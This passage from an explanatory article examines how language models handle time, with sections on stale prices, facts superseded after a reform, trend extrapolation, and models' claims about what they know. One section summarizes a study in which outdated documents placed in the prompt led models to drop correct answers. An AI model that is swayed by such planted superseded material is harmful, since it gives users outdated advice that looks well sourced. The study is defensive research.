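The team then mixed the two sets of answers. Using Gemini's answers only for the prompts that mention dates, a small share of the total, was enough to produce the confusion. Using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest prevented it. Deleting the prompts that mention dates had almost no effect, because the remaining Gemini answers still produced the confusion. To remove it, a developer apparently has to train on good answers about dates, not just leave out the bad ones. The problem may not be limited to Google. In a quick comparison by a reader who commented on the post, Google's Gemma models disbelieved dates not much more than Qwen3.5-27B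 did.

### What developers tell their models

Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends that system prompts for Gemini 3 Flash include the sentence "Remember it is 2026 this year", give the model's knowledge cutoff of January 2025, and tell the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries. Otherwise, a model that takes the year to be 2024 could search for the average rent in 2024 and return an old figure. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when the prompt contradicts that data. Its example is a prompt claiming that crabs are fictional, but a true statement about the present can also contradict the training data of a model with an old cutoff.

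In its prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also tells the model to neither confirm nor deny users' claims about events after the cutoff if it cannot check them by searching. A model following this rule in Karpathy's conversation would have said that it could not verify the articles, instead of calling them forgeries.

Anthropic also adds individual events to the prompt. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in the prompt for Claude Opus 5 about US export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to the notice, these events came after Claude's training data ended, and things may have changed again since it was written, so Claude should check for newer information if it can search. A model should treat a remembered price the same way, as a figure that may have changed and that it should check if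 it can.

These instructions all depend on someone supplying a date, and the Fable 5.1 prompt has no rule for a conversation without one.

### Working out the date without being told

A model without a date could still make a reasonable estimate. It can start from its training cutoff, add the usual delay before release, and then allow for the time that models stay in use. If questions arrive evenly over a model's life, the average question comes at

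cutoff + delay before release + half the time in use

Claude Fable 5 has a training cutoff of January 2026 and was released on 9 June 2026, a little over four months later, with a guaranteed year in use. The best single guess for today's date is the middle of that year, early December 2026, about ten months after the cutoff. The possible range runs from June 2026 to at least June 2027. For a price that grows by 5% a year, this means adding about 4% for the time since the cutoff, or between 2% and 7% over the whole range. If the remembered price dates from before the cutoff, the growth between that date and the cutoff must be added too.

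Other models were released sooner after their cutoff or stayed available for longer. Anthropic dates the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's training data to July 2025, and Willison dates the model's first published system prompt to 15 October, two and a half months later. Anthropic still listed the model among its most recent on 1 September 2026, thirteen months after its cutoff. A more extreme case is Claude Opus 3, whose training data stops in August 2023 but which still appeared alongside Fable 5 in Anthropic's list of cutoffs nearly three years later.

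In practice, questions do not arrive evenly. Many users move to a newer model as soon as one appears, which makes the average date earlier, but a developer who builds a product on one model may keep using it for years, which makes it later. The lower limit is more certain. People outside the company normally can't use a model before its release, so an ordinary user's question almost certainly comes at least a few months after the cutoff. A model that assumes no time has passed, as the OLMo 2 models in effect did when they answered 2023, will therefore nearly always be wrong.

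The model also has to estimate its own cutoff correctly, which Grok-4 and gpt-oss-120b did not do. Training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, so a model that seems to know little after the autumn of 2025 should conclude that its data probably runs a few months later. Its training data on release delays and retirements also describes earlier models, whose developers may have worked to a different schedule.

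Clues in the conversation should then change the estimate. A receipt dated March 2027 is better evidence than any average, and an unfamiliar product name suggests that the question comes from well after the cutoff. Such clues are not proof, because users write fiction and researchers run tests with invented dates like those in the previous section. But a date some months after the cutoff is normal, so it is not by itself a reason to suspect a trick. If a user asks for the year and there is no other information, the model can give its best guess, explain that it is inferring the date from its training data, and change its answer if the user corrects it.

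## When models repeat an old figure

A model that repeats an old figure may be giving the last value from before its cutoff, or an even older one that appears more often in its training text. In the rent example, the October 2024 average is £116 too low, and the average from a year earlier, about £1,191, is £220 too low. To correct the first error, the model has to estimate how much rents have risen since its cutoff. In the second case, it may already have learned a better figure and might give it if the question were worded differently.

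Few studies have measured how often either error happens with prices or wages. Most tests of outdated answers ask for names, such as that of an office-holder, because a wrong name usually shows which period it comes from. A wrong price could be out of date, badly estimated or made up.

### Estimates for dates after the cutoff

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for economic and financial figures from memory. Its training data ends in October 2023, and some of the figures were for October 2023 to February 2025.

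Each question gave a date, so the model did not have to work out what day it was. For dates after the cutoff, the system prompt also told the model, falsely, that its training data ran to 31 December 2025. The results therefore show what number the model gives when it has little reason to hold back, not how it would answer an ordinary question about today's prices.

For dates after its training cutoff, GPT-4o underestimated the daily closing levels of the S&P 500 share index by an average of 16.8%, the Dow Jones by 13.0% and the Nasdaq by 20.4%. Nearly all of the error came from underestimates. For dates before the cutoff, the typical error was between 0.5% and 1.8%.

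The paper does not compare these estimates with the last values before the cutoff, but the published series allow a rough comparison. The last column of the table gives the average error of a model that always repeats the September 2023 value.

| Series | GPT-4o's average error | Error from repeating the September 2023 value |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −16.8% | about −19% |
| FTSE 100 (UK shares) | −23.3% | about −6% |
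| Nikkei 225 (Japanese shares) | −32.8% | about −15% |
| US unemployment rate | −0.20 points | about −0.2 points |
| US inflation rate | +0.35 points | about +0.7 points |

For the S&P 500 and unemployment, GPT-4o did about as badly as a model that only repeats the last value. This doesn't prove that it was repeating, because adding growth of 7% a year to the September level would also have left the S&P 500 estimates about 15% too low, close to the model's result. The model gave no estimate for 62 of the 354 trading days, which could have moved the average by a point or two. For inflation, it seems to have expected about half of the actual fall.

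The FTSE 100 result looks like the second kind of error. An average error of −23% puts GPT-4o's typical estimate near 6,200. The index stood at about 7,600 in September 2023 and had last been as low as 6,200 in late 2020. The model had learned values from after 2020, since its typical error on the index before the cutoff was only 1.2%. It may have repeated older values, although it could also have predicted that the market would drop.

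Estimates for individual shares give a clearer sign that a model is repeating an old figure. GPT-4o's ten estimates for Alphabet, Google's parent company, were on average 138% too high. Alphabet had split each share into twenty in July 2022, which cut the price from over $2,000 to a little over $100. One estimate at a pre-split price would be enough to produce that average, and that price would date from more than a year before the cutoff. The estimates for the chipmaker Nvidia were 436% too high. Nvidia split each share into ten in June 2024, so even a model that correctly recalled the 2023 price would have given an estimate several times too high.

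Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, whose cutoff is December 2023. Its estimates for the S&P 500 were 14.7% too low, but it gave estimates on only 92 days and none on 234. Its estimates for the Dow Jones were 10.8% too high on average, so not every estimate after the cutoff lags behind a rising market.

### Older facts that win over newer ones

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) used this reform to test 67 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, by asking them in Vietnamese which province a given ward belongs to. When the question mentioned the 2025 reorganization, at least 20 of the models named the new province for at least half of the wards. These models had learned about the reform in training, so if one of them gives the old province, its training cutoff doesn't explain the error.

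Yet 14 of the 20 models named only the new province for at most 11% of plain questions. Some of them hedged, such as Claude Fable 5.1, which usually named the old province and then mentioned the change. Others didn't mention the change at all. GPT-5.5 named only the old province every time, even though it could state the current date on the service that Phan and Nguyen used.

When the question began with "as of" and a recent month, most of these models gave the new province, and six got every ward right. The date had much less effect in the system prompt, where developers usually put it. With reasoning switched off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of wards. When the models reasoned first and the date was in the question, seven of eight never gave only the old province.

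An old answer may be correct when the question names an abolished district, because the question could be about the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then mostly put the new province first, which suggests that their earlier answers had followed the question's wording. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

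Dates can also cause the opposite error. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 were about 20 percentage points less accurate on wards whose province had not changed, and they placed some of these wards in a neighboring province. A model would make a similar error with a figure if it added growth to a number that has stayed the same, such as a fee the government has frozen.

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for the same conflict in four small base models, using 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the old and new names. To exclude changes a model had never learned, they kept only those for which it assigned the new name a reasonably high probability when the question included a date. In 4% to 10% of these cases, depending on the model, the old name was more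 probable when the question had no date, but the new name was more probable when a date was included. For heads of state, the share reached 23.5% in one model.

They also copied part of a model's internal state from its run on the dated question into its run on the undated one. This switched the answer in 72% to 85% of the conflicts. The model therefore had the newer fact but had favored the older one.

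These rates are much lower than in the Vietnamese test, but the methods and the age of the changes both differ. Many of the office-holders had been in their posts for years before the models' cutoffs, so their names had time to accumulate in the training text, while the Vietnamese reform was recent for any model that knew of it. The lower rates fit the idea that models tend to give whichever fact appears more often in their training text. Hossain and colleagues call this a hypothesis and test it only indirectly, and Phan and Nguyen did not measure the training text either. The Wikipedia experiments of Cheng and colleagues, in which repeated copies of an old version shifted a model's effective cutoff, support the idea more directly.

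If frequency is the reason, models should make this error especially often with monthly prices and statistics, because a new value comes out before many people have written about the last one. Asking for the latest figure with a date attached is an easy way to test this, as long as the date falls before the cutoff.

Asking the model how old its figure is would be simpler, but the answer may be wrong. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*, checked the dates that models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B gave in their explanations. On average, the models combined a correct answer with a wrong date 21.7% of the time. One named the Swedish monarch correctly but got the start of his reign wrong. A model that misdated a rent figure would add growth for the wrong number of years.

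Models also give more outdated answers the older their cutoff is. Among six older open models in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2 had the earliest cutoff and gave the most outdated answers, but it also made up the most answers.

### Why anchoring is a different effect

Psychologists call a similar-looking effect "anchoring." In a classic experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 65 gave higher estimates, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

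*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeated this with six small open models, none newer than early 2024. The study averages all answers from 0% to 100%, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, rather than relying on a single written answer. In Llama 2 7B, changing the number on the wheel from 10 to 65 raised this average by 62.8 percentage points.

That is more than the 55 points between the two anchors, and Valencia-Clavijo suspects the model had seen the famous experiment in training. The study therefore also asked about other groups, such as French-speaking countries, and used other pairs of numbers 55 apart. Across these variants, the effect was robust in Llama 2 7B, Gemma-2B and Phi-2, but inconsistent in the three smaller models.

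These results are not evidence of outdated memory, because the experimenter chose the anchor and put it in the prompt, the anchor has no bearing on the answer, and the correct answer did not change over time. A remembered rent, by contrast, comes from the model's training and is real evidence about today's rent. The two problems also have different remedies. Deleting the number from the prompt removes an anchor but not an old memory. Adding today's date may help with an old memory, though it should have no effect on an anchor.

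Both effects can influence the same answer. Suppose a user writes, "I paid £900 in 2019. What is the average rent now?" The £900 may pull the estimate down, and so may the model's own outdated average. A researcher could separate the two effects by varying only the user's number. Some effect from that number would be reasonable, because a past rent is evidence of where the user lives.

### Whether a newer figure replaces the old one

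Including recent data in the prompt can keep a model from repeating an old figure and remove most of the error. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the S&P 500's closing levels for the two previous days, its typical error for dates after its training cutoff fell from 16.9% to 0.64%.

Other experiments find that models sometimes give a memorized answer even when the prompt contradicts it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) examines 31 models and reports that larger models tend to favor the memorized answer, and that models also tend to do so when the question is about a subject that appears often in training text. The pattern varies a good deal between model families and can change with the wording of the question or even with unrelated prose in the prompt. But experiments of this kind often supply a false fact, such as that Poland's capital is London. A model is right to ignore such a statement,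 and doing so does not show that it would ignore a true update.

Models almost always accept true updates. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. Four open models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials.

The models also followed outdated documents. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added a genuine but superseded document. Without an instruction to trust the document, Llama abandoned 30% of its correct answers and Qwen abandoned 37%. With an instruction to follow it, they abandoned 66% and 75%. Better knowledge gave little protection. GPT-5.5 had answered 83 medical questions correctly, but it abandoned 74 of those answers when given a single outdated document.

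In a further test, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model was to answer, from when the advice was valid to when it no longer was. This had little effect on the answers. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in at least 47.

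Prices and statistics rarely come with such a statement. A web page may give the average rent for October 2024 without mentioning newer figures, because none existed at the time. The reader has to know that the statistics office publishes a new average every month. If models treat figures as they treated this advice, a search that returns an old page could lead them to replace a reasonable estimate with an old number that looks well sourced.

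When Phan and Nguyen supplied old and new passages together, seven small models that had not learned of the reform gave outdated answers to 14% to 30% of the questions. Adding dates to the passages lowered that share by at most four percentage points. For five models that had learned of the reform, the share was at most 5%. That might be because what they had learned matched the newer passage, but these models also differed in size or developer. The safest approach is to leave out the old document. Ahmed and colleagues ranked search results partly by date, which reduced the share of overturned answers by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate.

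### When the last value is the best guess

For volatile prices such as exchange rates, repeating the last known value can be right. It is exactly right for a random walk, in which each change is independent of earlier ones and averages zero. This applies only to the latest value the model has learned, because an older value leaves out changes the model could have taken into account.

Many series also drift upwards. Let μ be the average yearly change in such a series and σ the typical size of the random yearly changes around it, both measured in logarithms. After h years, the expected squared errors are

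no-change estimate: hσ² + h²μ²

trend estimate: hσ² + h²σ²/n

where n is the number of past years used to estimate the trend. Both contain hσ², the part that nobody can predict. The no-change estimate adds an error for ignoring the drift, and the trend estimate adds one for measuring it imprecisely. The trend estimate is better when n is greater than (σ/μ)², however long ago the last value was.

For an exchange rate that drifts by 1% a year and varies by 10%, that takes more than 100 years of data, so the model should repeat the last rate. For a share index that grows by 7% a year and varies by 16%, a little over five years is enough. Rents grow steadily enough that even a short record justifies adding some growth. (Rent growth also tends to persist from one year to the next, which the formula leaves out.)

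By this standard, GPT-4o should have added something to the S&P 500's last known level, since it had memorized more than thirty years of closing prices. This would not have helped much, because growth of 7% a year would have added about 10%, while the index rose by 39% between the end of September 2023 and the end of February 2025. Most of the model's error came from a rise that it had no basis in its training data to predict.

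## When models extend a trend

In a closed-book test of trend extension, researchers ask a model for a figure from after its cutoff and compare the answer with the last figures it could have learned. They can instead put past values in the prompt and ask what comes next. Most researchers do the latter because they can generate as many series as they like without waiting for official statistics.

For *Introducing FORECAST* (2025), Yuan, Ding and Vlachos collected 2,256 settled questions from Metaculus. They gave 13 small models, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a closed-book test on the questions settled after each model's cutoff. Depending on the model, 23 to 81 of those questions asked for a quantity, such as how many spacecraft would land on the moon in a given year. The scores measure only how far each answer was from the outcome, so a model that repeated an old count could score the same as one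 that extended a trend badly.

When the prompt includes the series, it supplies the latest value and the period to forecast, so the main remaining source of error is the model's assumption about growth. A tendency that appears in this setting should also affect closed-book answers that a model works out from several remembered figures. It may not affect an answer based on a single remembered figure, which provides no trend to extend.

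The experiments also differ from ordinary questions. They mostly test predictions one or two periods ahead, while a user may ask about a monthly figure two years after the last one in the model's training data. The series also usually have no labels, so the model can't draw on general patterns in rents or fuel prices from its training data.

### How to measure overreaction

Many of these experiments use artificial series that follow the rule

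x_t = ρx_(t−1) + noise

Each value is the previous one multiplied by ρ (rho), the persistence of the series, plus a random shock. If ρ is 0, a shock has no effect on later values. If it is 0.5, half of a shock remains after one period and a quarter after two. If it is 1, shocks never fade and the series is a random walk. None of these series has a steady upward drift, so the experiments test how long a model expects a recent movement to last, not whether it would carry forward growth of 5% a year.

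The best forecast of the next value is ρ times the latest one. Suppose ρ is 0.5, the series is at 0, and a forecaster expects it to be at 0 two periods later. If the next value is 40, the best forecast for the period after that becomes 20, which is also the average outcome. A forecaster who raises the forecast from 0 to 32 will have an average error (outcome minus forecast) of −12, while one who raises it from 0 to 10 will have an average error of +10.

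Over many such forecasts, researchers estimate b in

forecast error = a + b × forecast revision

A good forecaster has a b of zero, because its revisions don't predict the errors that follow. A negative b means overreaction, and the answer of 32 gives a b of −12/32, or −0.375. A positive b means underreaction, and the answer of 10 gives a b of 10/10, or 1.

Perceived persistence is a more direct measure. It is the value of ρ implied by how strongly a model's forecasts follow the latest value. A forecast of 32 after a value of 40 implies a persistence of 0.8, and a forecast of 10 implies 0.25.

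Repeating the latest value counts as overreaction by both measures whenever shocks fade. Its perceived persistence is always 1, and its b is −(1 − ρ)/2. This b is negative because the revision is the latest change in the series, the error is the next change, and a rise tends to be followed by a partial fall when shocks fade. This helps reconcile these experiments with the repeated old figures in the previous section, since a model that relies too heavily on the last available number will appear to underreact when the true series grows and overreact when it returns to an average.

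### Two experiments with different results

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the past 40 values of such a series as numbers and asked it to predict the changes over the next one and two periods. They then revealed the next value and asked again. They repeated this for series with six different levels of persistence. The design copies an experiment in which people also overreacted.

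The table gives b for the model as released, with a warning in the prompt, and after extra training. The second column gives b, calculated from the formula above, for a forecaster who always repeats the latest value.

| Persistence (ρ) | Always repeating the latest value | Qwen3-32B | With a warning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.500 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.400 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
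| 0.4 | −0.300 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.200 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.100 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | −0.260 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

Qwen3-32B overreacted at every level of persistence, and most at 0, where shocks fade fastest. Its b there is close to that of simple repetition, but at higher levels its b is well below that of repetition, so the model must have done something worse than repeat. It may have extended recent movements, and its forecasts may also have been erratic. The regression can't separate these explanations, because a forecast that is too high by chance raises the revision and lowers the error, which pulls b below zero without any real overreaction.

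Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" made almost no difference. A warning that explained extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it helped more at high persistence than at low persistence. Fine-tuning on about 30,000 examples that gave the mathematically best forecast as the answer brought b so close to zero that the remaining differences could be due to chance. The examples came from different random series than the test.

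The fine-tuned model still did not forecast well two periods ahead. At a persistence of 0, the best forecast is always 0, but half of the model's two-period forecasts were above 10. The regression does not show this because b is zero whenever the one-period forecasts are right, however poor the earlier two-period forecasts were.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used the same kind of series and got better results from large models. They showed each model a chart of 40 values and asked for forecasts over five rounds, with 100 series at each level of persistence. For the next period, forecasts from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a persistence close to the true one. Forecasts from the smaller models GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash implied too much persistence, especially when the true level was low.

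The large models' perceived persistence was also too high when they forecast five periods ahead. This matters more for outdated knowledge than the one-period result, because today's figure is usually many periods after the last one the model remembers. However, perceived persistence can make the bias look larger than it is. In a five-period forecast, the weight on the latest value is persistence to the fifth power. If the true persistence is 0 and the latest value is 40, a model that answers 4 has a perceived persistence of 0.63, although its answer is off by only 4.

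The difference in models probably explains part of the disagreement between the two papers. In Bini and colleagues' experiment, the small and large models saw the same charts, and only the small ones predicted the next period incorrectly. Qwen3-32B is also far smaller than GPT-4 is thought to be. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), a study of simulated asset markets, found a similar ranking of models. It tested whether an agent's forecasts predicted the agent's own errors, which they shouldn't. They did for most agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and least often for those based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

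The studies also differ in design. Gao and colleagues asked for changes, which encourages a model to start from the latest value, while Bini and colleagues asked for the values themselves. Erratic forecasts also lower b but do not systematically raise perceived persistence, so the same model could do badly on one measure and well on the other. No model was given both tests, so how much each factor contributes is unknown.

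When Bini and colleagues gave the large models the formula that the series followed, but not the value of ρ, the models' forecasts for the next period became more biased. Assigning a role in the prompt can also have a strong effect. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, gave models invented financial data and prompted them to act as investors who believe that trends persist. The models' forecasts then carried up to 88% of a recent deviation from the average return into the next period.

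### Stock returns

Stock returns are a hard test for forecasters who extend trends, because stocks that do well one week or month tend to do slightly worse than others the next. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4o's rankings with those of people on Forcerank, a platform that ran contests in which users ranked ten stocks by expected performance over the coming week. For 1,283 contests, the researchers gave GPT-4o the stocks' returns over the previous 12 weeks, without names or dates, and asked it to rank the stocks.

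Both GPT-4o and the platform's users favored recent winners. In GPT-4o's rankings, the latest week's returns counted more than ten times as much as those of the week before, compared with about three times for the users. Since recent winners tended to fall back, higher rankings from GPT-4o tended to precede lower returns the next week.

Chen and colleagues also calculated a "degree of extrapolation," which rises with the overall response to past returns and with the emphasis on the latest ones. It was 38.1 for GPT-4o and 12.1 for the users. The comparison is not quite fair, because the users also had news and other information about the companies, while GPT-4o had only the returns. Past returns explained 35% of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings and 3% in the users' rankings. GPT-4o's greater emphasis on the latest week is harder to explain by this difference in information.

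GPT-4o still extrapolated when given price charts instead of numbers, so charts alone can't explain why the large models did well in Bini and colleagues' experiment. In a related test on the whole US market, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions were very similar to GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o's forecasts of stock returns were also too optimistic. Chen and colleagues gave the model 10,000 cases from 1926 to 2023. Each showed up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked for the next month's. The forecasts averaged 2.2%, while the past returns in the prompts averaged 1.4% and the actual next returns 1.1%. Fewer than one forecast in 200 was negative. Investors reasonably expect shares to earn something, which may explain part of this optimism, but not forecasts well above the past average.

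Gao and colleagues repeated the extrapolation test with Qwen3-32B on companies in the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2024. When a stock's return in the latest month was 10 percentage points higher, the model's forecast for the next month was 3.9 points higher, but the actual return that month was about half a point lower. The warning reduced the effect on the forecast to 2.3 points, and the instruction to be a rational investor raised it to 4.3. The optimism did not recur, since the model's average forecast matched the average actual return of 1.1%.

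Fine-tuning on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 overcorrected the extrapolation. A return 10 points higher now lowered the forecast by 1.2 points, more than twice the actual effect. The average forecast also rose to 2.9%. Evidently, correcting one bias in a model's forecasts doesn't guarantee better forecasts overall.

In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 search for prices, indicators and news up to a given date and then forecast a stock's return over periods from a day to six months. The models predicted gains in 69% to 70% of cases, although only 51% of the stocks rose. These recent models were also too optimistic, even with current information.

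Their predicted moves were also small, typically around 40% as large as the actual ones. Most of a stock's movement is unpredictable, so even an ideal forecast will usually be smaller than the outcome, and a forecaster with no useful information should predict a move close to zero. The small predictions therefore aren't necessarily underreaction, though Guo and colleagues count them as a weakness.

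Over the whole test, all three models scored higher than a simple momentum rule, which bets that recent price movements will continue. But for forecasts made between March and June 2026, the rule scored 42.5 out of 100 and the models scored between 28.1 and 38.6. One possible reason is that the earlier forecasts began in May 2025 and Claude Fable 5's training data runs to January 2026, so that data may have included some of the outcomes.

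The momentum rule's success does not mean that following trends works for stocks in general, because Guo and colleagues kept only cases in which the evidence available at the time pointed towards what later happened. On all 412 candidate cases from the same months, the rule scored just 28.3.

### Models whose training text ends in 1913 or 1930

An extreme case of outdated knowledge is a model trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on books, newspapers, patents and other English text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie described a 2026 with a billion people living in Europe, railways crossing the continent, and steamships linking London and New York in ten days. It also rated a second world war as unlikely, although its output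 included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe.

The population figure looks like a trend estimate. Europe had somewhat over 500 million people around 1930, and growth of about 0.7% a year would have brought it to a billion by 2026. It has about 745 million because birth rates fell. The ten-day steamship voyage doesn't fit a trend, since the German liner Bremen had already crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. It may be a figure or prediction from the nineteenth-century books in talkie's training text. Neither answer mentions air travel between the two cities, for which no long series of figures existed in 1930.

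These answers are only an illustration, because nobody has checked what talkie recalls about 1930 or collected enough figures from it to show a pattern. The billion could also have come from a prediction in a book. Models of this kind also recall far less about their own period than current models do. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that talkie could explain and correctly date 34.5% of a set of historical events from before its cutoff. Their own TypewriterLM, trained on text up to 1913, reached 6.2% at best.

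Some later information also got into the training text. Talkie can give details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, so its answers expressing doubt about such a war are hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, including one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running series that a catalog had listed under the first volume's date. Later information may also have reached talkie through post-training. Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to judge its answers and to write practice conversations, and they acknowledge that this shaped its behavior.

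Both teams also measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events were to each model. For talkie, surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Like the perplexity tests of effective cutoffs, these results are weak evidence about numerical estimates. To test those estimates directly, researchers could ask such a model for hundreds of prices and populations in 1930 and in later years, and calculate the extrapolation share for each.

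### When extending a trend helps

When a quantity grows steadily, a model that repeats the last value it saw becomes less accurate the more time has passed since its cutoff. If the quantity grows 2% a year, the old value is about 2% too low after one year and almost 10% too low after five. Small errors in the growth rate matter much less. If the model assumes 1.5% growth instead of 2%, its estimate is only about 2.4% too low after five years.

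The experiments on persistence become relevant to closed-book estimates when growth has recently been unusually fast or slow, because the model then has to judge how quickly it will return to its long-run average. If ρ is the persistence of the growth rate from one year to the next, the expected growth in year h after the last known figure is

long-run average + ρ^h × (latest growth − long-run average)

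In the rent example, the last figure is £1,295 and growth is 8.7%. If we assume, for illustration, a long-run average growth rate of 3% and a persistence of 0.5, expected growth is 5.9% in the first year and 4.4% in the second, which gives a rent of about £1,431. The actual figure was £1,411. A model that used a persistence of 0.8 instead would answer about £1,485, roughly £75 above the actual figure. That is still closer than either repeating the old rent or extending the full 8.7%.

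Price shocks need more care because the right answer depends on their cause. Suppose a fuel price jumps from 100 to 130 during a supply disruption just before the cutoff, and half of the remaining increase disappears every six months. Two years later, the expected price is about 102. Repeating 130 gives an answer 28% too high, and adding two more years of 30% growth gives 220, more than twice the expected price.

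A new tax has the opposite pattern, with one sharp rise followed by slow growth. If the tax adds 10 to a price of 100 and inflation adds 2, the price rises to 112 that year. After two more years of 2% inflation, it will be about 117, but a model that extends the 12% rise will estimate about 140. A correct estimate depends on why the price rose, which the price series doesn't show.

A language model may have an advantage over a purely numerical method in extending a trend when it can draw on news. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that policy announcements and news can change an outlook before any effect appears in the numbers. The case for a language model is weaker when it has only the numbers to work from. The survey cites an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved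 it.

A model can read the news and still weigh it poorly. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared how small models forecast when they saw only the latest news item on a question and when they saw every item in order. Seeing every item did not consistently help, and it often made models such as Qwen-7B and LLaMA-8B worse at revising their forecasts in the same direction as human forecasters. If larger models have the same difficulty with what they learned in training, years of reports about rapidly rising rents could outweigh a few later reports of a slowdown.

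## Whether models say that a figure may be out of date

A model that gives £1,319 as the average rent can add that it doesn't have the current average, that rents may have changed, or that its information ends in late 2024. The last warning lets the reader work out how old the figure might be.

A model can admit that it doesn't know a figure, warn that the figure may have changed, or state its training cutoff, but none of these replaces the others. A model that recalls the average rent for 2024 exactly should still warn that rents have moved since. If it can't recall the height of a hill, it should admit that, even though the height doesn't change. A cutoff date means little to a reader who doesn't know that the ONS publishes a new average rent every month. Most experiments measure only whether a model admits that it doesn't know.

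### Claims of knowledge and correct answers

Qian and colleagues built FinDendro for *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. It is a closed-book test of 2,226 dated US facts from January 1999 to September 2026. The facts cover twelve monthly series such as inflation and the oil price, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The right answer is always the value published at the time.

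In one question, the model only has to choose a value. For US inflation in June 2023, the options were 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. Another question lists each value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a best guess, with the statement "I do not know this value". The model's choice then shows both its answer and whether it claims to know it.

Many monthly figures barely change, so a model could often choose the right answer by repeating the previous month's value. This would have worked for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues excluded those when they measured knowledge. The Federal Reserve also kept its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they averaged accuracy over rises, cuts and unchanged rates. These controls left 1,340 facts, on which random guessing would score about 27%.

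| Model | Right on controlled facts | Claims to know (all facts) | Right when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 understated its knowledge, while the two small Qwen models greatly overstated theirs. But GPT-5's error is smaller than the gap between 76% and 38% suggests. The 38% covers all 2,226 facts, and the paper's figures imply about 45% for the controlled facts alone. The 76% also includes some lucky guesses. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know a value, a score of 76% means that it knows about 67% of them.

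The same adjustments nearly close the gap for two other models. GPT-4o would know about 32% of the controlled facts and claim to know 29%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 would know 37% and claim to know 36%. But Llama-3.3-70B would know about 22% and claim to know 52%.

A model can claim to know the right number of facts but be wrong about which ones it knows. Among facts from the same period, DeepSeek-V3.2 was only 8 percentage points more accurate on those it claimed to know than on the rest. The difference was 18 points for GPT-5 and 39 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's claims were the best indication of which facts it knew.

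Models understated their knowledge most on share prices. GPT-5 chose the right price 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then chose the correct price, $55.51. Such denials may be partly accurate, because recognizing a price among four options is easier than producing it unaided.

### Figures from after the cutoff

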